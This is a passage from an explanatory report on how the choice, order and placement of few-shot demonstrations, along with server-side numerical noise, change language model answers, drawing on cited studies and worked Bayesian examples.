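For Claude Sonnet 4.6, new examples changed 13 or 14 portraits out of 198, and noise changed three. For GPT-5.5, the numbers were about 23 and 18, a difference too small to establish much. The comparison may understate the examples' effect, because the researchers ran the original passes within two days but repeated the baseline 15 days later. Any change a provider made to its model in the meantime would count as noise.

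The 25.7% rate accumulated over six passes. The table shows that a single change of examples altered between 7% and 14% of the answers for these four models, so an operator who replaces a demonstration set once should expect a rate closer to that range.

A low flip rate can also come from a strong preference for one label. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a flip rate of 14.8%, but Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 87% of the time in the baseline pass and was only 64.0% accurate.

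### Why identical prompts give different answers

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still differ slightly between runs because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

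A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of these additions can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the programs running on the graphics chip split each sum differently depending on the batch size. The same request may therefore be processed with three others in the morning and thirty in the afternoon, and get scores that differ in the last digits.

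Rounding alone is not enough to cause the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that many of these programs give identical results whenever the batch has the same shape. On this account, answers vary because the user cannot control which other requests share the batch. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed affects only random draws, which temperature zero already removes.

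*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, which found that the outputs of reasoning models at temperature zero also change with the number and type of graphics chips and the precision of the stored numbers. Some serving software has begun to offer calculations whose results do not depend on the batch.

Differences this small matter mainly when the top two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also notes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that in a long answer, one changed token can make all the following text diverge. Noise may differ so much between models because a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict passes through more near-ties than one that answers at once. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

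New demonstrations also change a model's scores, usually by much more than the last digit, so they can reverse both near-ties and wider gaps. The answers for some portraits will therefore flip under either treatment, so subtracting the noise rate from the rate with new examples gives only a rough estimate of the examples' effect.

### Steady scores and changing answers

In the portrait test, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 Flash kept almost constant scores while changing many of their answers.

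| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, five random draws | Flip rate, six passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.9 points | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.9 points | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3 points | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 points | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 points | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8 points | 34.8% |

Accuracy changed less for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 Flash than for Claude Fable 5, even though they changed their answers on more than twice as many portraits. Their new mistakes mostly offset their new correct answers.

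Chance alone produces a good deal of cancellation. Suppose that two prompts differ in correctness on a share d of n cases, and that each difference is equally likely to favour either prompt. If the differences are independent, the standard deviation of a prompt's accuracy is

√(d / 2n)

With 500 cases and d = 0.25, this is 1.6 points. The typical 2-point standard deviation in *Order Matters* could therefore come from changes to a quarter of the answers or more. It could equally come from changes to only a few per cent, if most of them went in the same direction, so accuracy alone does not show how many answers changed.

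By the same formula, GPT-5.5's accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points if its passes had differed only through independent noise affecting 9.1% of the 198 portraits. The actual standard deviation was 6.1 points, and the small changes to the test images can explain only a little of the gap. So some example sets probably made the model worse on many portraits at once, although a simple count of flips barely distinguishes the effect of the examples from noise.

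The same pattern appears inside models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that rearranging twelve demonstrations left the average margin between the labels unchanged, but moved the margin by more than one unit on a logarithmic scale for half of the prompts. One unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, enough to turn a 50/50 split into 73/27.

Some of the changes behind a score may be what the user wanted. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* includes a test in which a model counts the legs of animals in pictures, some of them edited to show an unusual number. On the edited pictures, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to give the usual number for the species. Sixteen demonstrations raised its accuracy by 32.6 points on those pictures but lowered it by 7.0 points on pictures of ordinary animals. The overall gain of 20.7 points does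 not show the new mistakes, which would matter most to a user whose pictures were all of ordinary animals.

### Where the demonstrations stand and how the prompt is worded

A developer can also move all the demonstrations together to a different part of the prompt. Many chat models receive a system prompt, which holds general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. They placed the same five demonstrations at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. Demonstrations at the end of the user's message come after the query.

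On MMLU, average accuracy was 34% without demonstrations, about 69% with demonstrations in each of the three positions before the query, and 45% with demonstrations after it. The differences among the three earlier positions were below 3 points and not statistically significant. These MMLU results therefore support putting demonstrations before the query, but not the paper's general advice to put them at the very start.

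Individual answers still changed when the examples moved between the earlier positions. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and under 10% of those of a 70-billion-parameter one. Cobbina and Zhou also report that nearly all summaries changed when the examples followed the query. This is weaker evidence, because they count a summary as changed if its word overlap with a reference text shifts by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and harmless rewording can cause a shift that large.

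Adding demonstrations can make a model less sensitive to other parts of the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions while changing small details of the template, such as capital letters and separators. It examined how combinations of words contributed to the final answer, as well as the answer itself.

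To find the contribution of a pair of words, they hide one or both and record v, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the right answer. The joint effect of the pair is

I = v(both shown) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither)

For "green hand", meaning a beginner, this isolates what the two words convey together but not separately. The same principle extends to larger groups. If a group's effect is a under one template and b under another, the relative change is

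|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

which is 0 when nothing changes and 2 when the effect reverses its sign. Qin and colleagues average this over the groups with a substantial effect.

The most stable model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 1.27, and the least stable, a Mistral base model with 7 billion, scored 1.75. Even a score of 1.27 is equivalent to an effect growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5. Most of the effects were unstable even when the final answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer may therefore be close to changing, although the score does not measure how close.

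Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity. Almost all instruction-tuned models were steadier than their base models, in line with the earlier comparison of Alpaca and LLaMA. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series. Models that use all their parameters for every token were steadier than those that send each token through a few specialised parts. Adding demonstrations made every tested model less sensitive, and for most of them the first demonstration helped more than any later one. All four factors mainly steadied the effects of small groups of words and did much less for large groups, whose effects were the least stable. The pattern also held for open-ended tasks and for paraphrased or reordered instructions.

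These results concern the wording around the demonstrations. Qin and colleagues did not swap the demonstrations, so a prompt with examples may be less sensitive to its template but still depend on which examples it contains. A small test by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. They kept the labelled portraits the same and told four models to answer as a typical person in their twenties or sixties. At most 6.7% of the answers on 60 portraits changed, which is within the range that noise alone produced in some of the models.

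### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the problem?

Some apparent changes come from how researchers score the answers. A program that accepts only "B" may reject "The answer is (2)", even though both refer to the same option. A prompt that changes only how the model phrases its answer will then seem to change the model's accuracy. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates and compared conventional scoring with scoring by another language model.

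On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, which compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper also gives a 17-point range for Gemma 2 under the judge, which must be an error, since 12 values spanning 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) Rankings of four open models were also more consistent under the judge, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

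This is good evidence that some earlier studies overstated how much accuracy depends on the template, but much weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable. Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 14% for the science questions on which Gemma 2's accuracy had hardly changed, and 48% for a set of graduate-level questions. With 12 templates, each answer had many chances to change, and the count includes random variation between runs. But rigid matching cannot be the cause, because people judged the meaning of each answer.

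The experiment varied templates, not demonstrations. Demonstrations usually show the model what form its answer should take, which leaves less room for this kind of error. Scoring had little influence on the portrait test. The models had to answer "REAL" or "AI", and only 23 of the 3,762 answers in the baseline pass were neither. When Kim and colleagues counted only switches between these two words, the flip rate fell from 25.7% to 24.7%.

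## Why it happens: theory and measurements inside the model

Replacing the demonstrations can justifiably change a model's answer, because the new examples may point to a different rule, but reordering them normally should not. Bayesian inference, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in, expresses this distinction mathematically.

### The Bayesian ideal

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each task it might face, called the prior. It multiplies each one by the probability that the task would produce the demonstrations in the prompt, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Its prediction combines the predictions of all the tasks:

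p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D)

Here x is the query, D the demonstrations and t a possible task. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the two factors as inferring a hidden variable and then using it to predict.

Xie and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that language models do something close to Bayesian inference. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model can predict the next word better if it infers them. On this account, a prompt full of demonstrations resembles another document, and the model infers the task as it would infer a subject. Zhou and colleagues credit this work as the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. Its experiments used small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and artificial text. They show that next-word prediction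 can produce such behaviour, but not that large models trained on real text work this way.

If the examples are independent once the task is known, the probability of the whole set under a task is the product of each example's probability. The order of the examples doesn't change this product, so it doesn't change the prediction either, a property called exchangeability. Using different examples changes the probabilities being multiplied and can change the prediction.

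Take a bare case in which the demonstrations are only labels, three positive and one negative, and the learner must give the probability that the next label is positive. With a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of positives as equally likely, the probability is

(1 + number of positives) / (2 + number of cases) = 4/6 = 0.67

The formula does not depend on the order of the cases. A set with two labels of each kind would give 3/6, or 0.50, and the evidence justifies that difference. If each case instead counts half as much as the next newer one, the weights from oldest to newest are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

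| Order, oldest first | Weight of positives | Total weight | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, equal weights | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Positive, positive, positive, negative | 0.875 | 1.875 | 0.48 |
| Negative, positive, positive, positive | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.71 |

The same four labels now favour "negative" in one order and "positive" in another. This calculation illustrates recency but does not model a transformer, which does not discount older examples at a fixed rate.

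### A test of the ideal

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a property that every exchangeable learner must have. They call it the martingale property:

p(case n + 1 = z | first n cases) = p(case n + k = z | first n cases)

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of 100 patients, in which a company has a language model invent the other 50 one at a time. Before it invents any, its forecasts for patient 51 and patient 100 should be identical, because nothing distinguishes the two. Adding invented patients to the prompt must not shift the forecast on average, because they are not evidence about the drug. Falck and colleagues call such a shift an "introspective hallucination".

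Researchers gave the models sequences from a known source, such as 50 zeros and ones where each digit had a 30% chance of being a one, and had each model continue the sequence many times. They then checked whether the average drifted along the continuations, and whether later changes were correlated with earlier values. They ran a standard Bayesian model in the same way to see how much variation to expect from chance.

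On zeros and ones, most of the models passed when they added 25 cases, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when they added 100, partly because a longer continuation gives a model more chances to depart from the rule, as Falck and colleagues note. A model with a 1% chance of departing at each step has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The failures on numbers from a bell curve are stronger evidence because they occurred on short continuations. Llama 2, Mistral and both sizes of GPT-3 clearly failed on continuations half as long as the data, and only GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short continuations of invented patient records written as text.

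Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in the models they tested is not Bayesian. They used synthetic data, and the newest model they tested was GPT-4, so the result may not apply to current models or ordinary prompts. The result also doesn't show which reorderings of the demonstrations would change which answers.

A model can pass the martingale test and still be affected by the order of its demonstrations. Consider a learner that estimates the probability of a positive case and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new case, counting a positive as 1 and a negative as 0. From 0.50, a positive followed by a negative takes the estimate to 0.60 and then 0.48, while the reverse order takes it to 0.40 and then 0.52. This learner still has the martingale property, because if it generates positive cases with probability equal to its current estimate, the upward and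 downward moves cancel on average.

### What departing from the ideal costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian but argue that the departure may cost little. They measure cost by log loss, −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. An even guess between two labels costs one bit. If the Bayesian probabilities are b, a model with probabilities q pays on average an extra

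KL(b ‖ q) = Σ b · log₂(b / q)

bits per prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average extra cost over random orders splits into two parts. One is the extra cost of the prediction averaged over the orders, and the other is the price of using a single order instead of that average.

In the recency example, b is 0.67 for positive. The order that gave 0.48 adds 0.098 bits of log loss and the one that gave 0.71 adds 0.006, an average of 0.052. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.60, which adds only 0.015, so using a single order adds 0.037 bits more on average than using both. That difference is under 4% of the log loss of an even guess, even though the preferred label changed between the two orders. When probabilities are close to one half, labels can flip often with little added log loss.

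Chlon and colleagues measured this excess in bits on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 examples of zeros and ones, it was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. Their inequality limits the average squared difference in probability between two random orders of the examples to twice the average excess in natural units. If 0.020 bits were the average over orders, the probabilities from two orders could still typically differ by up to 17 percentage points.

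Most prompts also have far fewer than 256 examples. With four possible symbols and four examples, the smaller model's excess loss was 0.116 bits even after averaging over orders, compared with 0.005 bits after 256 examples.

On MMLU exam questions with eight demonstrations, the probability that the smaller Qwen gave to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across 16 orders of the demonstrations. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 of 1,200 questions, but on 40 of these at least one order gave the correct answer the highest probability, so the order determined whether the model was right on at least 3% of all questions. When the task was to answer from up to 60 passages of evidence, using a single order instead of averaging over orders increased the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen and 0.014 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a tenfold difference between models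 of similar size.

The reply makes the failed tests look less serious for someone who scores probabilities over many predictions, but it does little to reassure a user who receives only the top answer to one question.

A rival theory compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in ordinary training. In this account, the demonstrations act as training data while the model reads the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report that several researchers derived or constructed transformers that behave this way, but others found only a weak correlation in practice. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that in-context learning and gradient descent react differently to the order of demonstrations, so gradient descent does not account for the observed order effects either.

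### When more demonstrations help

The Bayesian account implies that evidence from demonstrations should eventually outweigh everything else in the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, a paper from March, prove a version of this for instructions. They assume that:

- the tasks form a finite list, and the intended one has a prior probability above zero;
- any two tasks produce distinguishable examples, which are drawn independently;
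- small changes to an instruction have a limited effect on how strongly it points to a task;
- training has given the model the Bayesian predictor, up to some error.

For two instructions i and i′ with the same N demonstrations, they show that with high probability, once N is large enough,

|p(y | i) − p(y | i′)| ≤ 2β · exp(−αN)

The constant α measures how strongly each demonstration separates the intended task from its closest competitor, and β covers influences that do not grow with N. The difference shrinks exponentially as long as the instruction stays the same throughout the prompt, even if it is wrong, or varies only among correct wordings.

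Suppose, for example, that the only possible tasks are addition and multiplication, equally likely at first, and that each example is four times as probable under addition. An instruction that wrongly favours multiplication by 64 to 1 cancels the evidence from three examples. After six examples the odds favour addition by 64 to 1, and after ten by 16,384 to 1. Repeating the wrong instruction next to every example doesn't change these odds, because the copies are not separate evidence.

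If every example comes with a different wrong instruction, and each instruction favours multiplication at odds of 3 to 1, the examples still win, but slowly. Each example favours addition at 4 to 1, so each pair multiplies the odds of addition by only 4/3, and it takes 15 pairs to pass the 64 to 1 that three examples would give without instructions. If each instruction favours multiplication at 5 to 1, every added pair makes the wrong task more likely.

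When wrong instructions vary between demonstrations, the March theorem's upper limit on sensitivity stays above zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. This allows sensitivity to persist but does not prove that it will. Tong and colleagues stated the result more carefully in October in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, which distinguishes instructions that were paired with the intended task in training from instructions that never were. If instructions of the second kind vary, the prediction is guaranteed to settle on the intended task only if the evidence from the examples grows faster than the combined pull of the instructions. For a single unfamiliar instruction, the result depends on a further assumption about how the model generalizes to wording outside its training data.

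Both papers tested the idea with three-digit addition on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The demonstrations always gave correct sums, but some prompts replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign, and others used a random wrong sign in each demonstration. When the wrong sign stayed the same, sensitivity started high and fell as the number of demonstrations rose to 50. When the signs varied, sensitivity rose in the March measurements and remained irregular in the October ones. The October test used a single query on one model, so it illustrates the theorem more than it confirms it.

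The theorems also fit the earlier test with countries and sports, because examples that are consistent with several rules make α small. In a similar experiment that asked for a person associated with a company, Tong and colleagues found that the large Qwen model was 85% accurate with eight clear examples and 65% accurate with eight ambiguous ones.

In this framework, two large sets of demonstrations for the same task should lead to nearly the same prediction, since both identify the task. The Bayesian predictor ignores the order of demonstrations, so any effect of reordering them is part of the error term, the gap between the real model and the ideal predictor. The theorems do not show that this gap shrinks as demonstrations are added. This fits the earlier experiments, in which more demonstrations made models less sensitive to the template but did not reliably make GPT-2 less sensitive to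 order.

### How position changes a demonstration

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token and revises it layer by layer. In the attention step, each position takes in a weighted average of information from other positions. Most language models use causal attention, which gives every later position a weight of zero.

Suppose a prompt contains demonstrations A, B and C in that order, followed by the query. In the first layer, the tokens of A can draw only on A, those of B on A and B, and those of C on all three. In the second layer, the query can draw on all the demonstrations, but A's representation was formed without B or C. If A moves between C and the query, its representation can include information from both B and C. The query's representation is then computed from different numbers, although the text of every demonstration is the same.

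In a toy calculation, each of three demonstrations is a single number, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Every position replaces its number with the average of the numbers it can draw on, and the query then averages the three results.

| Order and attention | First position | Second position | Third position | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 with causal attention | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0, 1, 1 with causal attention | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
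| Either order, no position hidden | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With one round of averaging instead of two, the query would get 0.67 in either order, so the difference arises only when layers are stacked. In this toy case the earliest demonstration has the most influence, the opposite of the recency bias in GPT-3. Causal attention can therefore make order matter, but which positions have more influence in a real model also depends on the attention weights learned in training.

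In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared causal language models with prefix models, in which the processing of each part of the input can use information from all the others. They tested each case with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. On film reviews with five possible ratings, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave a wrong answer in at least one order for 58.4% of the cases it got right by majority vote. For Flan-T5-XXL, a prefix model, the share was 6.7%.

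Flan-T5-XXL is a poor comparison because it was also much less accurate than Llama, at 36% against 48%. A third model, Flan-UL2, is a better comparison because it was more accurate than Llama, at 55%, and its share was still only 10.1%. On MMLU, the shares ranged from about 10% to 11% for the prefix models and from 18% to 25% for the causal ones.

Xiang and colleagues also moved one demonstration through the prompt and compared the representations of one of its tokens across positions. In Flan-T5-XL, the similarity between these representations usually stayed above 0.90, where 1 means identical direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it fell as low as 0.55, and the representation from the first position differed most from the others. Causal attention would produce this pattern, but the evidence is correlational. The two groups of models differ in training as well as attention, and the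 researchers present the link as a hypothesis. Removing the causal restriction from a finished model is not a clean test, because they expect it to damage performance badly. Later trials of retraining and redesign are also relevant.

The order of demonstrations can also affect a model's answer through position encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands. Chlon and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each demonstration, leaving the weights, text and causal attention unchanged. They tried 16 orders for each of 64 items on two tasks. In one task, the model predicts the next symbol in a random sequence, where order should not matter. In the other, the first demonstration is the relevant one, so order is part of the task.

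| Task | Position numbers | Variance between orders | Log loss (natural units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order irrelevant | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| Order irrelevant | Restarted | 0.0002 | 0.636 |
| Order relevant | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| Order relevant | Restarted | 0.0105 | 0.660 |

On the first task, restarting the position numbers cut the variance about 21-fold and made the predictions slightly worse. On the second task, it made the predictions much worse. A model needs position information for some tasks, but the same information causes unwanted variation in others.

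This is the strongest causal evidence here about the source of order effects, and it complicates the hypothesis about causal attention, because most of the variation disappeared while causal attention was still in place. But the demonstrations were simple symbols, so information from one does little to help the model process another. Results might differ for labeled sentences, and no experiment described here separates the two causes for such prompts.

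Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch and found almost no order sensitivity in the one without position encoding. They concluded that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the problem. The experiment cannot support this conclusion for ordinary language models. It did not test causal attention, which those models use, and the final step of the small transformers combined all positions in a way that ignores order unless there is an encoding.

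### Where the information from demonstrations goes

If the model does not go back to the full text of each demonstration when it processes the query, some positions must collect the relevant information beforehand. *Label Words Are Anchors* (Wang et al., 2023) proposes that the label words do this. In the early layers, a label word such as "positive" gathers information from the text before it. In the later layers, the model uses the label words to form its answer.

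Their evidence for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, is partly correlational and partly experimental. Using measures that combine attention weights with their influence on the output, they found that information flows into the label words in early layers and out of them in late layers. When they cut the label words off from the preceding text in the first layers, the model's output changed much more than when they did the same to other words. Cutting the label words off in the last layers had little effect.

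This account could link causal attention to the effect of demonstration order. The model's representation of the first label can contain information only from that demonstration and any instruction before it, while its representation of the last label can contain information from the whole set. The experiment did not test this link, and its model was much smaller than those now in use.

Later studies support the broader idea that a small part of a model's internal state carries the information from the demonstrations. According to Zhou and colleagues, Todd and colleagues (2024) used causal methods to identify a small number of attention heads that transport this information in Llama 2 and GPT-family models. Chlon and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could recover the running counts of symbols almost perfectly from the representations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether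 the model uses these counts, they copied a four-dimensional part of the representation from one run of the Qwen model into another run with different counts. The difference between the label scores moved 85% to 88% of the way to its value in the first run, and copying random parts had no such effect. In a second task, which required matching keys with values, the difference moved only 25% to 34% of the way, so much of the relevant information lay elsewhere. None of these studies confirms the specific role of label words.

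Information can be present inside a model without affecting its answer. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* with invented maps, such as a four-by-four grid with a fruit at each point. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk through the grid, and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. Up to 32 demonstrations, each with different fruit positions, improved the accuracy of three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

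A probe, a simple formula trained to read the map from the model's representations, worked about equally well with and without demonstrations, but the demonstrations moved the map into different directions within the representation. Relative to erasing random directions of the same size, erasing the map reduced performance more when the prompt contained demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues infer that demonstrations made the model rely more on information it already held. They varied only the number of demonstrations, not which ones or their order, so the same mechanism may or may not explain why answers flip between sets of demonstrations.

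### Recognising a task or learning one

Demonstrations can point to a task that the model already learned in training, such as judging whether a review is favourable, or they can teach it a new link between inputs and labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) calls the first task recognition and the second task learning.

"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" used random labels to test whether models recognize a familiar task from demonstrations, and abstract labels, such as numbers or symbols, to test whether they learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. With GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave better results than guessing but improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both.

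These experiments changed the prompt, so they show what a model can do with each kind of evidence but not which internal parts do it. The earlier tests with meaningless and reversed labels independently support the distinction.

The distinction also affects how much the choice of demonstrations should matter. In Bayesian terms, a familiar task has a high prior, so a few clear examples of any kind should identify it. A company's private scheme for sorting messages has a low prior, and the demonstrations may be the only evidence of the boundaries between its categories. Different sets of demonstrations can then justify different answers near those boundaries, even for a learner that ignores the order of the examples.

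## What happens in systems built on demonstrations

Demonstrations in a working product change even when no researcher is swapping them on purpose, and how often they change depends on where the product gets them.

### Where products get their demonstrations

The simplest method is to write a few examples once and send them with every request. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a sample prompt for labeling product reviews as positive, neutral or negative, with one example of each. The same three examples precede every new review, so apart from run-to-run noise, the label for a given review can change only if someone edits the prompt or the model changes. Fixed examples also save money, because OpenAI's servers can reuse computation when many requests begin with the same text.

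Other products choose examples separately for each query. They keep a store of solved cases, convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and put the cases closest to the query into the prompt. Two customers who describe the same fault in different words may then get different demonstrations, so the wording of a message can affect its category both directly and through the choice of demonstrations. Adding a case to the store can also push another out of some prompts without anyone editing those prompts.

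An assistant with a memory of past tasks can work the same way, except that nobody chose those tasks as examples. A wrong answer that the assistant saved may come back later as a mislabelled demonstration. Two users with different histories can also type the same question and send the model different prompts.

Small models that operate software can depend heavily on the examples they are shown. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four kinds of task: calling web services, querying databases, navigating websites and typing commands. Five examples raised its average success rate from 25.5% to 47.0%. The gain was 36 percentage points on web services but only 4 on typed commands. The failure counts imply 50 tasks of each kind, so a 4-point gain is two tasks. These results compare five examples with none, so they do not show how much the model's actions would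 change with different examples.

### What the model developers advise

Much of the problem would disappear if the newest models no longer needed demonstrations. Whether they still do matters most for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The three largest Western developers give different advice about using demonstrations with these models.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has to meet more complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions very closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. OpenAI wrote the guide for o3 and o4-mini and now files it with its older documentation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to much newer models, gives no advice on examples.

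Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is more favourable to examples. It covers the company's current Claude models, several of which always reason before answering, and describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It also states that a few good examples improve accuracy and consistency. For reasoning, it suggests showing a problem, the method and the expected answer. It advises varying the examples so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns.

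Google's *Prompt design strategies* goes furthest, advising developers to include examples in every prompt and adding that they can even remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google's *Include few-shot examples*, written for its cloud customers, instead advises always accompanying examples with clear instructions. The cloud guide's advice is safer because a handful of examples often fits more than one task.

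None of the companies gives measurements to support this advice, so it is better evidence of what developers do than of what works. It still suggests that demonstrations will remain common in products built on Claude and Gemini. If a product drops them, its answers no longer depend on which demonstrations are chosen or how they are ordered, but its instructions must define the task on their own. The shop, for example, would have to specify whether a frozen payment page counts as billing.

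### How a small change reaches the results

If the shop adds an example to fix one recurring mistake, the edit can also change the answers to messages that the model used to sort correctly. In the portrait test, changing the examples once altered about 10% of four recent models' answers on average, though some of that was noise. At that rate, re-sorting an archive of 10,000 messages would put about 1,000 of them in a different category. A rise in "technical" complaints after the edit might then be due entirely to the new example. OpenAI recommends testing prompt changes on representative cases before release and introducing them in stages where necessary.

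A prompt can also stop working well when the model changes. OpenAI warns that even two versions of the same model may give different results, and advises developers to tie a product to a specific version, which postpones the problem only while that version remains available. Anthropic reports that instructions that once got a model to use its tools can make its Claude Opus 4.6 model use them too often, and that reminders to check its work can make Claude Opus 5 check too much. These cases concern instructions, but in the earlier experiments, good orders of demonstrations did not carry over between models either.

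A recent update can move a product's demonstrations without anyone editing them. OpenAI's programming interface has a separate field for instructions, which may include examples of correct responses. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the interface places the contents of this field after the user's input. If a developer keeps demonstrations there, upgrading will put them after the query. In Cobbina and Zhou's tests of open models, demonstrations helped much less in that position than before the query. GPT-6.2 may well do better with demonstrations there, but a developer would have to test it to know.

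Operators also have less control over noise than researchers who run their own models. GPT-6.2 does not accept a temperature setting or return token probabilities, so an operator cannot turn off random sampling or see which answers were nearly tied. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

Many products divide a job into steps and pass each answer on as the input to the next prompt. If the shop's first prompt files the frozen payment page under "billing", the second may look up the refund policy, and the third may write a reply that offers a refund. The later prompts receive the category but not the fact that it was a close call. Suppose a change of demonstrations alters 10% of the answers at each of n steps, independently, and that any altered answer changes the final result. The share of changed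 results is

1 − (1 − 0.10)ⁿ

which is 34% for four steps. Real chains may do better, because a later step can ignore or repair an earlier mistake.

A later step can also hide an earlier error by turning visibly damaged input into a believable wrong answer. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) studied systems in which one program reads the text from a scanned document and a language model then extracts the details. The first program misread the date on one receipt, 7/6/2016, as "7/0z018", and the language model returned 7/02/2018. The cause was poor character recognition, not the demonstrations.

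### One document task with twenty sets of examples

Anvari also tested the demonstrations in such a system directly. Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) extracted pairs, such as a field's name and its value, from 47 business forms. Each prompt contained three solved forms. The forms to be read came from clean text, so the test did not involve character recognition.

Anvari chose the demonstrations by ranking training forms on features such as length, number of fields and repeated field names, and averaging the ranks into a complexity score. A program then drew 20 sets of three forms: five sets of simple forms, five of moderately complex forms, five of complex forms, and five with one form of each kind. No form appeared in two sets, and Anvari fixed all the sets before running the models.

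The score, called Value F1, measures how many words the extracted value shares with the correct one. If the form says "12 High Street" and the model returns "12 High St", two of three words match and the score is 0.67. A field the model misses scores zero. The table gives the average percentage score across the sets of each kind, with the lowest and highest set scores in brackets.

| Forms in the set | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
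|---|---|---|
| Simple | 51.5 (48.5–54.0) | 55.3 (53.1–58.2) |
| Middling | 57.9 (53.7–61.8) | 58.3 (55.3–63.2) |
| Complex | 55.1 (53.0–56.7) | 57.0 (52.2–60.4) |
| One of each | 54.4 (53.2–56.0) | 58.2 (54.7–60.0) |

Among middling forms alone, the choice of set changed both models' scores by about 8 points, more than the 6.4 points between Qwen's best and worst strategies on average. A developer who follows a sensible rule for picking examples can therefore still get a good or bad set by luck.

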